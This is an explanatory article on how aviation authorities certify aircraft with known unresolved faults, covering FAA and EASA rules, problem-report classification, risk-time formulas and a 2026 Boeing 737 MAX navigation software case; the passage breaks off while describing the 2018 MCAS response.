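# Certifying safety-critical systems that have known, unresolved failure modes

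## What certification promises and how a known fault complicates it

Certification is how a public body, the certification authority, decides whether a product whose failure could kill people may enter service. Governments use it for aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines, medical devices and, in many countries, road vehicles. The certificate records that the company seeking approval, called the applicant, has shown that the product meets a published set of safety rules. It also sets limits on how people may use the product.

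Authorities know that complex machines contain faults nobody has found, so a certificate does not promise that the product is free of them. The decision is harder when the applicant or the authority knows a specific way the product can fail and the applicant has not removed it by the time the decision is due. This is called a known unresolved failure mode, and a recent example is in the engine anti-ice system of Boeing's 737 MAX 7. Aircraft certification is the model here because its rules are public and unusually explicit about who has to prove what.

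### What an aircraft certificate states

An aircraft needs a type certificate, which covers its design, and an airworthiness certificate, which covers the individual machine. Known design faults fall under the type certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, published online as eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. The certificate includes the type design (the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define the product), the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations with which the FAA records compliance, and any other conditions. A pilot who exceeds the operating limitations is therefore flying outside what the FAA approved.

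In the United States any interested person may apply for certification, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. Under EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, anyone applying to certify a large aeroplane must hold, or be obtaining, a separate approval of their competence as a design organisation. They must also submit a programme covering the design, its intended use, the proposed means of showing compliance and a schedule.

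The applicant bears the burden of proof. It must show that it meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify in a statement that it has complied. It also carries out the inspections and tests, and the FAA may add its own. Reliability flights must include at least 300 hours of operation if the aircraft has a turbine engine of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. If the applicant's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, testing stops until the applicant has shown corrective action. The FAA can refuse a design without proving that it is dangerous if the applicant hasn't supplied the required proof. But an applicant who does supply it has a right to the certificate, and the FAA cannot withhold it because of general unease.

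That right depends on two findings in section 21.21 of the eCFR text. First, the FAA must find that the design meets the applicable requirements, or that other factors compensate for any airworthiness provision it does not meet and provide "an equivalent level of safety". Where a design has novel features for which the regulations lack adequate standards, the FAA writes special conditions, which the design must also meet. The second finding, required only for aircraft, is that nothing about the design "makes it unsafe" for the category the applicant has applied for.

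The separate safety finding is important for known faults because rule-writers work from past designs and accidents, so a new design can satisfy every rule and still contain a hazard. An applicant who answers a reported fault by saying it breaches no rule has addressed only the compliance finding.

Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the agency issues a certificate if its own checks have not found any non-compliance and if "no feature or characteristic has been identified" that may make the product unsafe. The second condition is explicitly about what is known. It also makes objections easier to justify, because "may make" covers more than "makes". Read literally, the European text leaves less room for a known fault than the American one, though neither specifies how likely or how severe the harm has to be.

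The authority can make either finding without checking everything itself. Under the EASA rules, the applicant divides its project into groups of evidence and proposes how closely the agency should check each one. EASA reviews the proposal and decides. The decision depends on how likely it is that a breach of the rules has gone unnoticed in each group, and on whether such a breach would be critical. Novel or complex work raises the likelihood rating, and an applicant's good record lowers it. If the likelihood is rated "very low", the group falls into the lowest of four risk classes even if a breach would be critical. EASA then verifies none of that evidence during the project, although it may sample files in its general supervision of the company. A certificate therefore depends partly on trust in the applicant. The authority's knowledge of faults does too, because the applicant must report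 difficulties that might call for closer checking and will usually be the first to see them.

### Failure modes, severity and probability

Whether a known fault prevents approval depends first on what it can do and how often. For large aeroplanes, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular giving official guidance on one acceptable way to comply, defines the relevant terms. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. A failure mode is the way the part fails. A failure condition is the resulting effect on the aeroplane and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances. One failure mode can therefore lead to several failure conditions. For example, a valve that sticks shut may delay a departure if the aeroplane is at the gate, but endanger the aeroplane if it is climbing through cloud.

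The FAA sorts failure conditions into classes by severity and ties each class to a maximum frequency.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; crew copes easily | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or higher workload; possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
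| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew may not perform reliably; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

The average is the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 75,000 hours would accumulate 75 million hours. A hazardous condition at its limit would occur about seven or eight times in the fleet. A catastrophic condition at its limit would be expected 0.075 times, which means it has roughly a 7 per cent chance of ever occurring in the fleet. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition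 to occur during the life of the whole type.

The figure of 1 in a billion comes from a rough calculation that the FAA traces to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They concluded that system failures should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours. The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole.

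The numerical targets are guidance, while the binding requirement uses the verbal terms. The FAA did not add the hazardous class to that requirement until it published an amendment in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Under the guidance, a calculated result for the two rarest categories can still count as being on the order of the target if it is within a factor of three.

In other respects, the standard is stricter than the table suggests. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the applicant calculates it to be. The FAA also warns that a result of 1 in a billion is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. This warning is especially important for known faults, because many of them are discovered when they occur on a test rig or in flight. If a test aircraft has a failure that the applicant's analysis shows to be extremely rare,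 there is a problem with the analysis as well as the aircraft.

Software and other design mistakes are harder to fit into the table. The FAA calls these errors and distinguishes them from failures, which they may cause. Engineers can estimate from experience how often a worn bearing will fail per hour, but a wrong line of code is in every copy of the aircraft from the first day and takes effect whenever its triggering conditions occur. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly integrated systems. Applicants may rely instead on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors whose rigour depends on how severe the consequences could be. An applicant can still leave an error uncorrected after the process finds it. If the record of such a problem has not been formally closed by the time of approval, it is known in aviation as an open problem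 report.

### Before approval and in service

A fault that nobody has found does not prevent certification, because neither the applicant nor the authority can act on it. Protection against unknown faults comes from design (backup systems, separation, margins) and from reporting once the product is in use. The holder of an American type certificate must report listed kinds of failure, such as engine failures and fires caused by equipment, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. *Certification of aircraft and related products, parts and appliances* (2013) similarly requires European holders to run a system for collecting, investigating and analysing data on failures and defects.

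When an applicant finds and fixes a fault before approval, the work takes time and money but does not change what the authority has to decide. The applicant must show that the altered design complies, and the authority then assesses a product without the fault. However, the repair can introduce new errors and invalidate tests made on the earlier version.

If a known fault is still open, the FAA must take it into account when making its findings. Section 21.21 contains no exception for a fault that the applicant promises to repair later. The evidence must show that the product meets the requirements and is safe with the fault in it, perhaps because a limitation keeps the aircraft away from the conditions that trigger the fault. If the evidence shows otherwise or leaves doubt, the FAA cannot make the findings and the applicant does not get the ordinary certificate.

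Once a product is in service, doubt about its safety is no longer enough to keep it from flying. A type certificate remains effective until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date, so the fleet can keep flying unless the authority acts. To intervene, the authority must establish that an unsafe condition exists and order a remedy. In the United States, this order is called an airworthiness directive. If a design or manufacturing defect has made the product unsafe and needs correction, the manufacturer must supply the data for the directive.

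The same fault can thus keep a new aircraft out of service and leave an existing one flying while engineers prepare a repair. There are good reasons for this difference. Withholding a first approval has little effect on the public and mainly burdens the applicant and customers awaiting delivery. Grounding a fleet strands passengers, cuts off places with no other link and penalises operators who bought an approved product in good faith. It may also lead some travellers to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The authority's control over exposure (the hours, flights or uses during which the failure could occur) also differs. Before approval, there is no exposure in service until the authority allows it. Afterwards, exposure is already accumulating, and the practical question is how quickly a repair can reach every aircraft.

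The argument is limited by its assumption that delay does little harm, which is plausible for one more model of airliner but much less so for a medicine whose patients have no alternative, or for a new product considerably safer than the one it would replace. The rules also don't always keep the two situations apart. Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88, which took effect in June 2001, required holders of type certificates for larger turbine airliners to review their fuel tanks for ignition risks and design any necessary changes within 18 months. The FAA could extend the time for design work, partly on the basis of interim safety measures. Manufacturers whose applications were already pending could receive the certificate first and then had at least 18 months to comply. This is a weak precedent for an applicant whose fault is specific to its own product, because the fuel tank hazard affected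 a whole class of aircraft, and refusing to certify the newest designs would have done nothing about the older ones already flying.

### Conditional and staged approval

An authority may have options between plain approval and refusal. Conditional approval lets the product enter service on stated terms, such as a limit on use or a repair by a set date. Staged approval allows wider use in steps, once the applicant has supplied the evidence required for each step.

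Suppose a company applies to run a small electric ferry, and tests have shown that its battery monitor sometimes gives false readings at temperatures below freezing. Under a conditional approval, the ferry could carry a full load of passengers from the start, but only above 3°C, and the company would have to replace the monitor by 30 June. Under a staged approval, the ferry would carry only cargo for its first 500 hours, then ten passengers, then forty, and the authority would review the monitor's record before each increase.

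If the company then does nothing, it is in breach of the conditional approval on 1 July, and the authority has to enforce the deadline against a ferry that people now depend on. Under the staged approval, the ferry keeps carrying cargo, and the company has to return with evidence before it can do anything more. Conditional approval therefore suits a fault whose trigger and remedy the authority understands, while staged approval is better when the authority is unsure how often a fault occurs or what else may be wrong. An authority can combine them, for instance by adding the temperature limit to each stage.

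American aviation rules include a provisional type certificate, which is time-limited and has features of conditional approval. Under the eCFR text, it lasts 24 months for Class I and 12 months for Class II, and the applicant need only certify that the aircraft "substantially" meets the requirements for flight characteristics. The provisional certificate requires less complete proof, but the FAA must still find that nothing would make the aircraft unsafe within its operating limits. EASA allows a narrower exception. It may issue a type certificate before the applicant has shown compliance for operational suitability data, which cover matters such as crew training, as long as the applicant does so before anyone uses the data.

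An authority that knows of an unresolved fault must first decide whether it is a safety problem. If it is, the authority must decide how long, if at all, the public may be exposed to the risk. That decision narrows the choice between refusal, exemption, operating limits and approval in stages. Finally, the authority sets any conditions and decides how to enforce them. Schedule pressure, meaning pressure to decide by a date for reasons other than safety, can distort any of these decisions. The same decisions arise for automated vehicles, medical AI and general-purpose AI models, which developers train for many tasks rather than one certified use.

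## Deciding whether a known fault is a safety problem

Aircraft software and electronics can be approved with recorded problems still open, so someone has to decide which ones matter to safety. Before approval, the applicant classifies its own problems and the authority can check the result. Once aircraft are in service, the authority decides whether a fault is an unsafe condition, meaning one that requires mandatory corrective action. The two tests have different thresholds. In autumn 2026, the FAA had to judge a software fault present in some Boeing 737s already in service and in a model awaiting certification.

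### Sorting open problems before approval

The European procedure is EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), whose technical content the agency developed jointly with the FAA. It is guidance, so an applicant may use another method if EASA accepts it as equally safe. It applies to electronic systems, including their software, that could contribute to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition (the three most severe classes).

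A problem report can describe odd behaviour, a departure from the development plan or a defect in the project's records. It is resolved once engineers have corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, but it is closed only after a formal review confirms this. Open reports therefore include faults that engineers have already repaired as well as faults nobody has worked on, so their number is a poor guide to safety.

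The applicant puts each open report into one of at least four classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | What the applicant must explain if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Problems that may lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules | Why the safety effect is acceptable, and any limits on use |
| Functional | Other problems that affect, or could affect, what the equipment does | What keeps the safety effect minor or nil, and any limits on use |
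| Process | Departures from the development process that cannot affect safety or function | How far the process fell short, and why there can be no such effect |
| Life-cycle data | Defects in project records that do not come from a process failure | Why there can be no effect on safety or function |

If more than one class fits, the applicant must use the highest. For example, a missing requirement looks like a defect in a document, but the applicant may classify it as a life-cycle data problem only after ruling out the three higher classes. EASA introduced this rule because the classes in the earlier industry scheme overlapped. Some applicants may have used that scheme to put problems linked to major failure conditions in the second-highest class.

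A problem report belongs in the process class only if the problem *cannot* affect safety or function. This rule has its greatest effect when testing is unfinished. Suppose a pump controller must shut down within two seconds of overheating, and the team never tested this because someone left the test out of the plan. The omission is a process mistake, but the applicant cannot file it in the process class, because nobody knows whether the controller shuts down in time until the team runs the test. EASA uses an incompletely verified requirement as an example of what not to file as a process problem. The report goes into the significant or functional class instead, which puts pressure on the applicant to finish the testing.

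A fault's classification also depends on what already limits its harm. An applicant or supplier may count mitigations that it knows of and controls. If another company controls the mitigation, the applicant or supplier must first validate it with that company, and the mitigation must remain acceptable under the aircraft's approval. For example, a sensor maker can't just assume that the display maker's software will reject a false reading.

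Suppliers often don't know enough about the aircraft to judge a fault's final effect. If a fault could be functional in one installation and significant in another, the supplier should classify it as significant. EASA's example is an engine that loses thrust. Engine rules treat this as a minor effect, but it may be much worse for the aircraft, so the engine manufacturer must use the higher class unless it can confirm otherwise. The aircraft manufacturer may later lower the class because it knows about protections that the supplier could not take into account.

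A significant problem may stay open at approval if the applicant has enough mitigation or justification to show that its safety effect is acceptable. Otherwise, the applicant should resolve it before approval. EASA sets no numerical test for "enough", so the hardest cases depend on judgement. To inform that judgement, the applicant must work out any resulting limits on use and any links with other open problems. For the top two classes, it must also identify the underlying technical cause, because without knowing the cause it can't be confident that it has found every trigger.

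The authority receives the summary of open problems only if it asks for it. Otherwise it relies on the applicant's classification, and if the applicant puts a dangerous problem in a low class, anyone is less likely to examine that problem.

### Finding an unsafe condition

Certification depends on predictions about how often parts will fail and how well crews will follow procedures, and service experience can prove those predictions wrong. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition*, explains how to judge a fault when that happens. For aircraft systems, engineers examine the fault's actual effects and the actual failure rates. The authority then assumes an unsafe condition if nobody can show that the aircraft still meets its safety targets for hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions.

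An authority must generally establish danger before it can act against an aircraft in service, but the British guidance treats a lack of proof as sufficient where the possible outcome is grave enough. The test for systems covers only failure conditions classed as hazardous or worse, one step above the threshold for a significant open problem. A fault that can cause a major failure condition, such as a large increase in crew workload, may therefore need a documented justification before approval but not count as an unsafe condition afterwards.

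If a failure stays hidden until someone inspects the part, engineers have little data on how often it happens and should assume a high rate. Faults in backup emergency systems or fire protection often lead to mandatory action for a similar reason, since it is hard to show that the aircraft still meets its targets.

When crew error is part of the problem, the UK CAA recommends a systematic review, if necessary by a team of designers, pilots and human factors specialists. Reviewers should check whether the design makes the error easier to make, whether indications alert the crew, whether a pilot with standard training understands the system, and whether the manuals are clear and usable. They should also look for similar past events. A fault can therefore be unsafe because of how people are likely to respond to it, even if the aircraft remains controllable.

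In the United States, the FAA takes such questions to its Corrective Action Review Board, a panel of its own safety experts. The board reviews the evidence, which can include the manufacturer's internal safety review, and decides whether the fault needs action. In some cases, it may decide only whether action is urgent. After bird strikes in 2023 let smoke into two Southwest Airlines 737 MAX aircraft, the board found that the engine problem did not warrant immediate action, according to KSL's *FAA will not require immediate 737 MAX engine action after bird strikes*. Boeing and Southwest continued to work with regulators on the problem.

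The FAA issues Special Airworthiness Information Bulletins for concerns too minor for an airworthiness directive. A typical example, FAA's *Pitot/Static Anti-Ice System* (2026), covers air data probe heaters on older 737s. It states that its recommendations are not mandatory and that the concern is not an unsafe condition warranting a directive.

### The 737 MAX navigation fault

The 2026 fault is in versions U14 and U14.1 of the flight management computer's software, which GE Aerospace developed for Boeing. The computer holds the planned route and helps the autopilot fly it. Its vertical navigation (VNAV) function keeps the aircraft at the planned altitude at each point along the route.

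The 737 Max software fault appears after a missed approach, when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, if the crew breaks off a precision approach flown on autopilot and then changes the programmed route, vertical navigation (VNAV) can disengage. This leaves the autopilot in a simpler mode of pitch control, and the crew has to take extra steps on the next approach. Tabnak's *وقتی یک خط کد، بوئینگ را دوباره به دردسر انداخت* (2026), an Iranian news report, says the triggering change is an instruction to fly directly to a point that is not on the approach or the route leading into it.

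Accounts differ on how much automation the crew loses. Boeing told CBS News that the autopilot continues to work and that all pilots train to land without VNAV. NDTV's *Boeing Identifies 737 MAX Software Glitch That Could Disrupt Navigation System*, citing the Wall Street Journal, includes one scenario in which pilots may have to fly manually without some autopilot functions. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*, citing the website Simple Flying, gives the most alarming account, in which the aircraft leaves its path and the pilots must suddenly take over.

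WestJet, a Canadian airline, discovered the fault in November 2024 during a flight to validate a 737 MAX for service. It was the first to report the fault to Boeing with supporting data, according to Reuters' *Selon une note de service, WestJet a été la première à signaler*. Boeing concluded in February 2025 that the fault was not a safety issue, and it did not meet the company's threshold for a formal safety review.

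On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) certified the 737 MAX 7 with version 14 installed. Boeing told all 737 operators about the fault only in late August, 21 months after WestJet's report. It promised further guidance by November and a permanent repair in early 2028. After operators sent more information, Boeing held a formal review and sent the findings to the FAA in September.

The 2028 date probably came from Boeing's ordinary release schedule. *Boeing Avionics Updates* (Jirucha and Matyas, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026, had already listed the next version, U14.2, for the first quarter of 2028. The fixes it described were mostly for text messaging between pilots and controllers, and none was for this fault. Adding a repair to the next planned update is reasonable for an inconvenience but would be very slow for a hazard. Boeing later said it was trying to bring both dates forward.

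By late September the FAA was close to certifying the MAX 10, the largest and commercially most important of the new models, but it paused to examine the fault. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency had not concluded whether flight safety was at stake but would delay the aircraft "until we're satisfied that we don't have an issue here" (quoted in American Machinist's *Boeing 737 MAX Faces a New Software Issue*). Aircraft already using the software kept flying, because the FAA's uncertainty justified delaying a first approval but not grounding a fleet.

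The Corrective Action Review Board met on Friday 2 October and found that the fault was not a safety concern. The FAA's reasons were that pilots keep full control of the aircraft and that the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*). Boeing would tell airlines how to recognise and handle the condition, and the FAA would publish an information bulletin and consider further action if it received new information. The bulletin, dated 3 October, also covers older 737s with the affected software, according to Tabnak. It does not require operators to act.

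The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October without making a repair a condition of approval, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). Boeing had used version 14.1 in the certification tests, and the Jerusalem Post report indicates that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 could run only on U14 software at that point. The certified MAX 10 therefore almost certainly carries the fault. The permanent repair was still in development in early October, according to AVweb, an aviation news site.

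*Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported on 4 December that Southwest would soon receive its first MAX 7 and was expected to carry passengers on the model in spring. In September, Southwest had told Boeing that it would not accept new aircraft with the affected software. Unless Boeing has since made another version available for the MAX 7, Southwest's new aircraft will have the software it refused.

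### How strong the finding is

The FAA's two reasons are consistent with its treatment of other 737 faults. In early 2026 it issued a directive on several MAX models after reports of excessive cabin and flight deck temperatures that crews could not control with existing procedures, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026). In November it ordered repeated tests on about 300 older 737s because a monitor might fail to activate when the engines produced unequal thrust. The aircraft could then roll unexpectedly, and the pilots could lose control if they did not notice in time, according to UA.News' *FAA mandates inspections of certain Boeing 737 Next Generation aircraft* (2026). Crews had no working remedy for the first fault and might get no warning of the second, but with the VNAV fault they have both a warning and a familiar way to continue.

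The FAA has also treated a 737 software fault with a narrow trigger as unsafe. A 2019 directive prohibited crews from selecting certain runways on older 737s with particular software, and the FAA replaced the directive after Boeing developed new software. A rare trigger therefore does not by itself make a fault acceptable. The effects of the fault once triggered also matter, and WestJet's opinion on them carries weight because the airline found the fault and had no obvious reason to play it down. WestJet told the Wall Street Journal that it did not consider the fault a safety issue and that its procedures and training were adequate.

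The main doubt is about workload. A missed approach happens close to the ground, often in bad weather, when the crew is already busy. An airline source asked CBS News, "Are you introducing distractions at the worst possible moment?" The FAA doesn't address this in its published reasons. Full control means that a crew *can* fly the aircraft safely, even if they have to do it by hand. It doesn't establish how likely a tired crew is to make a mistake while doing so. Estimating that requires simulator trials or service data.

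The answer would also affect how to classify the fault before approval. Under AMC 20-189 it is at least "functional", because it removes a function. If it can raise workload enough to cause a major failure condition, it is "significant", and the applicant would need to show that crew procedures sufficiently mitigate it. The FAA could still have approved the aircraft with the fault open, but it would have needed much more explicit evidence about crew behaviour.

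Service experience can't yet show whether the fault is a safety problem. Boeing did not know how many aircraft had the software, because airlines don't have to tell it when they install an update. Alaska, American, Southwest and United said that none of their MAX aircraft in service used it. Without a count of flights with the software, and especially of missed approaches, few reports could mean either that the fault is rare or that few crews have been exposed to it.

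Airlines' refusal of the software is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. United joined Southwest in rejecting new aircraft with U14, but *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines had avoided the update for years because of other glitches. Their refusal therefore reflects their opinion of the whole release, and perhaps a general wariness of Boeing after two MAX crashes killed 346 people. It does raise the question of whether several tolerable glitches could combine to overload a crew, which a review of one fault may miss. Airlines could avoid that risk on the MAX 8 and MAX 9 by using the older software, but they had no such alternative on the new models.

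The evidence supports the FAA's decision not to declare an unsafe condition. It gives less support to the broader statement that the fault is not a safety concern, because a fault can add to risk without reaching the threshold for mandatory action.

### Signs of misclassification

A low classification is most clearly suspect when nobody has established the problem's effect. The two lowest classes require a reason why the problem cannot have an effect, and past tests that showed none are not such a reason. An authority should ask for that reason, and for the technical cause of any problem rated functional or higher.

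A reviewer should also be suspicious when the class depends on someone else's action. The supplier may be counting on another company's monitor, or the manufacturer may be counting on a pilot response it has never tested under realistic workload. It is worse if the procedure or bulletin meant to reduce the risk does not yet exist. In each case the reviewer can classify the problem again without the unconfirmed mitigation. If the problem moves up a class, the applicant has to prove that the mitigation works.

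A low failure rate must be based on a known number of flights or hours, and even then reviewers should estimate the rate of hidden failures cautiously. They should also look at related reports together, because an applicant can make one serious problem look like several small ones by recording each symptom separately.

Finally, users may treat a fault as more serious than its official class by continuing to report it, writing their own workarounds or going back to an older version. This is a reason to reopen the assessment, but it does not prove the assessment wrong, because users can have other reasons for acting this way, as the US airlines did. In the VNAV case, Boeing's first assessment in February 2025 reached the same answer as the FAA's board did in October 2026. But because Boeing had rated the fault below its threshold for formal review, most operators did not hear of it from Boeing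 for another 18 months, and so could not warn their crews or report similar events.

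## Calculating how long a known risk may be carried

Aircraft usually keep carrying passengers after an unsafe condition is found, while engineers design a repair, suppliers make the parts and airlines fit them. European and American regulators each have a method for calculating how long this may continue. Both methods compare the risk that accumulates before the repair with a fixed allowance. Regulators wrote these methods for defects in aircraft already in service, so they do not entitle an applicant to initial certification of a design with a known fault.

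### The European reaction-time rule

EASA's guidance GM 21.A.3B(d)(4) starts from a target for the whole aircraft: technical faults of all kinds should cause no more than one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. An aircraft that flies 60,000 hours in its life therefore has at most a 6 in 1,000 chance of being lost to a technical fault. EASA reserves a quarter of this lifetime risk for known defects awaiting repair and leaves the rest for the ordinary risk of the design. It assumes that ten such episodes will occur during the aircraft's life and gives each an equal share:

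1/10,000,000 per hour × 60,000 hours × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.00015

Each aircraft may therefore take on a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per episode. The time this allows depends on how dangerous the defect is:

allowed mean hours = 0.00015 ÷ the defect's catastrophe rate per hour

The last column below converts the hours for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Catastrophe rate due to the defect, per flight hour | Allowed mean hours | Calendar time |
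|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | About 5 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 | About 2½ weeks |
| 2 in 1 million (cut-off) | 75 | About 9 days |

The cut-off protects the people on individual flights. Without it, the formula would allow an hour and a half of flying with a defect that causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 hours. That would hardly change the aircraft's lifetime risk, but the passengers on that flight would face 1,000 times the target rate. EASA therefore stops the table at 2 in a million per hour, 20 times the target. If a defect is worse than that and no interim measure reduces the risk, the aircraft should stop carrying passengers.

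The allowed hours are an average across the affected aircraft. If airlines make repairs at a steady pace, the last aircraft can wait about twice the average. Interim measures also extend the allowed hours by lowering the rate. For example, an inspection that catches three quarters of dangerous cases reduces a rate of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 40 million, which raises the allowed hours from 1,500 to 6,000.

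Reserving a quarter of the risk is a policy choice, and ten episodes is an estimate. If an aircraft went through twenty episodes and used the full allowance each time, known defects would use half of the lifetime target. Total risk would be 25 per cent above the target if the design also used its full share. This error is tolerable for a rule of thumb, and small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of a defect's catastrophe rate.

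### The fleet cap

An allowance per aircraft does not depend on how many aircraft have the defect. EASA therefore also limits the probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the repair period to 0.1.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft have a defect that causes a catastrophe once in 10 million flight hours. The table allows a mean of 1,500 hours, but the fleet would then fly 1.5 million hours with the defect, and the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.15 (about a 0.14 probability of at least one). This is above the cap, so the mean time has to fall to 1,000 hours, or four months instead of six.

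The cap starts to limit the permitted time at the same fleet size for every defect. An aircraft that uses its full allowance has a 0.00015 chance of catastrophe, so that size is 0.1 ÷ 0.00015, or about 667 aircraft. In larger fleets, the permitted time is inversely proportional to the number of aircraft. For the same defect in a fleet of 5,000, it would be 200 hours.

Even with the cap, the rule allows a good deal of risk. A large fleet that reached the cap in each of ten episodes would lose one aircraft on average to defects engineers already knew about. The justification is that repeated groundings also have serious consequences, as discussed earlier.

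The cap is least useful for a newly approved model. The fleet is small at first, so the cap rarely applies, although each delivery adds exposure. The reserve is also meant for unexpected problems found after approval. An applicant whose model enters service with a known fault would be using it up from the first day.

### What zero observed failures prove

Both methods need a failure rate, but engineers may have found a defect on a test rig or in a software review before it has caused any failure in flight. A clean record does put an upper limit on the rate. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

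e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*T*

Flying 3,000 test hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 per hour. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take a fleet 30 million hours without a failure, which is ten years of flying for 1,000 aircraft. Showing that the rate is below even the cut-off of 2 in a million takes 1.5 million hours, and a shorter clean record can't by itself rule out a defect serious enough to ground the aircraft. The 6.5 million flight hours that Boeing cited for the 737 MAX engine anti-ice fault would support an upper bound of about 4.6 in 10 million.

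Engineers may have other reasons to believe the rate is lower, such as tests of the part or knowledge of what triggers the fault. They should count only exposure in which the failure could have happened. For the 737 navigation fault, that means certain missed approaches, not all flight hours. The bound also assumes a constant rate, so a clean record from young aircraft is weak evidence about a part that wears out. Within those limits, the same formula works for other kinds of exposure, such as patients treated or tasks given to an AI model.

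The FAA allows a less cautious estimate when there have been no failures. Under its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, analysts may estimate the failure rate as 0.693 divided by the exposure. At that rate, there would be a 50 per cent chance of seeing no failures over the exposure. The 95 per cent upper bound is more than four times higher. After 6.93 million hours without a failure, the FAA's estimate would be 1 in 10 million per hour, for which the European table allows 1,500 hours. The upper bound from the same record would allow only about 350.

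### The FAA's method

The TARAM handbook, first published in 2011, covers transport aeroplanes. Before then, such decisions rested on engineering judgement, according to a draft FAA policy statement. The FAA released a draft revision of the handbook for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The formulas and figures here come from that draft revision.

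The European rule counts catastrophes, whereas the FAA mostly counts expected deaths. For a fault with a constant rate, the calculation is:

expected deaths = frequency × daily use × aircraft × days × conditional probability × fatal injury ratio × occupants

The first four terms give the number of times the fault is expected to occur. The conditional probability is the chance that an occurrence leads to a specific accident, such as a runway overrun. The fatal injury ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number of people aboard, based on past accidents of that kind, including those in which nobody died. It can exceed 1 because the deaths counted include those on the ground.

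A software error doesn't fit the first term because it is present on every flight. The FAA tells analysts to instead use the frequency of another event in the chain leading to the accident, such as the sensor failure that triggers the error. They then estimate how likely the remaining events are.

The agency's Corrective Action Review Board compares the results with these guidelines:

| Decision | Measure | Guideline |
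|---|---|---|
| Is this a safety issue? | Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life without mandatory action | 3 |
| Is this a safety issue? | Risk of death for one occupant, per flight hour | 1 in 10 million |
| How long may the correction take? | Expected deaths before the correction is complete | 3, or 1 for the initial response to a fatal airline crash |
| Is urgent action needed? | Risk of death for one occupant, per flight hour | 1 in 1 million |
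| Must passenger flights stop? | Risk of death for one occupant, per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 |

Counting deaths alone would allow more crashes of small aircraft. Three expected deaths equal 0.02 crashes of an aircraft carrying 150 people, but 0.06 crashes of one carrying 50. For aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants, the FAA therefore uses the figure of 0.02 directly, weighting each accident by the share of occupants killed.

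The American guidelines are stricter than the European rule for a large fleet but looser for an individual flight. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, suppose each carries 180 people and every catastrophe kills all of them. The fleet would reach three expected deaths after its aircraft had flown a mean of about 167 hours each, or three weeks, compared with 1,000 hours under the European cap. However, the FAA says passenger flights should stop entirely only when the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 per hour, five times the European cut-off. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, it advises considering urgent action and keeping passenger flights to a practical minimum.

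The FAA describes these figures as guidance that neither limits nor compels action, although risk should be the board's main consideration.

### The December 2018 assessment of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by pushing it down. On 7 November the FAA issued an airworthiness directive reminding pilots what to do if the tail surface moved without their command, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. The permanent fix was to be a change to MCAS.

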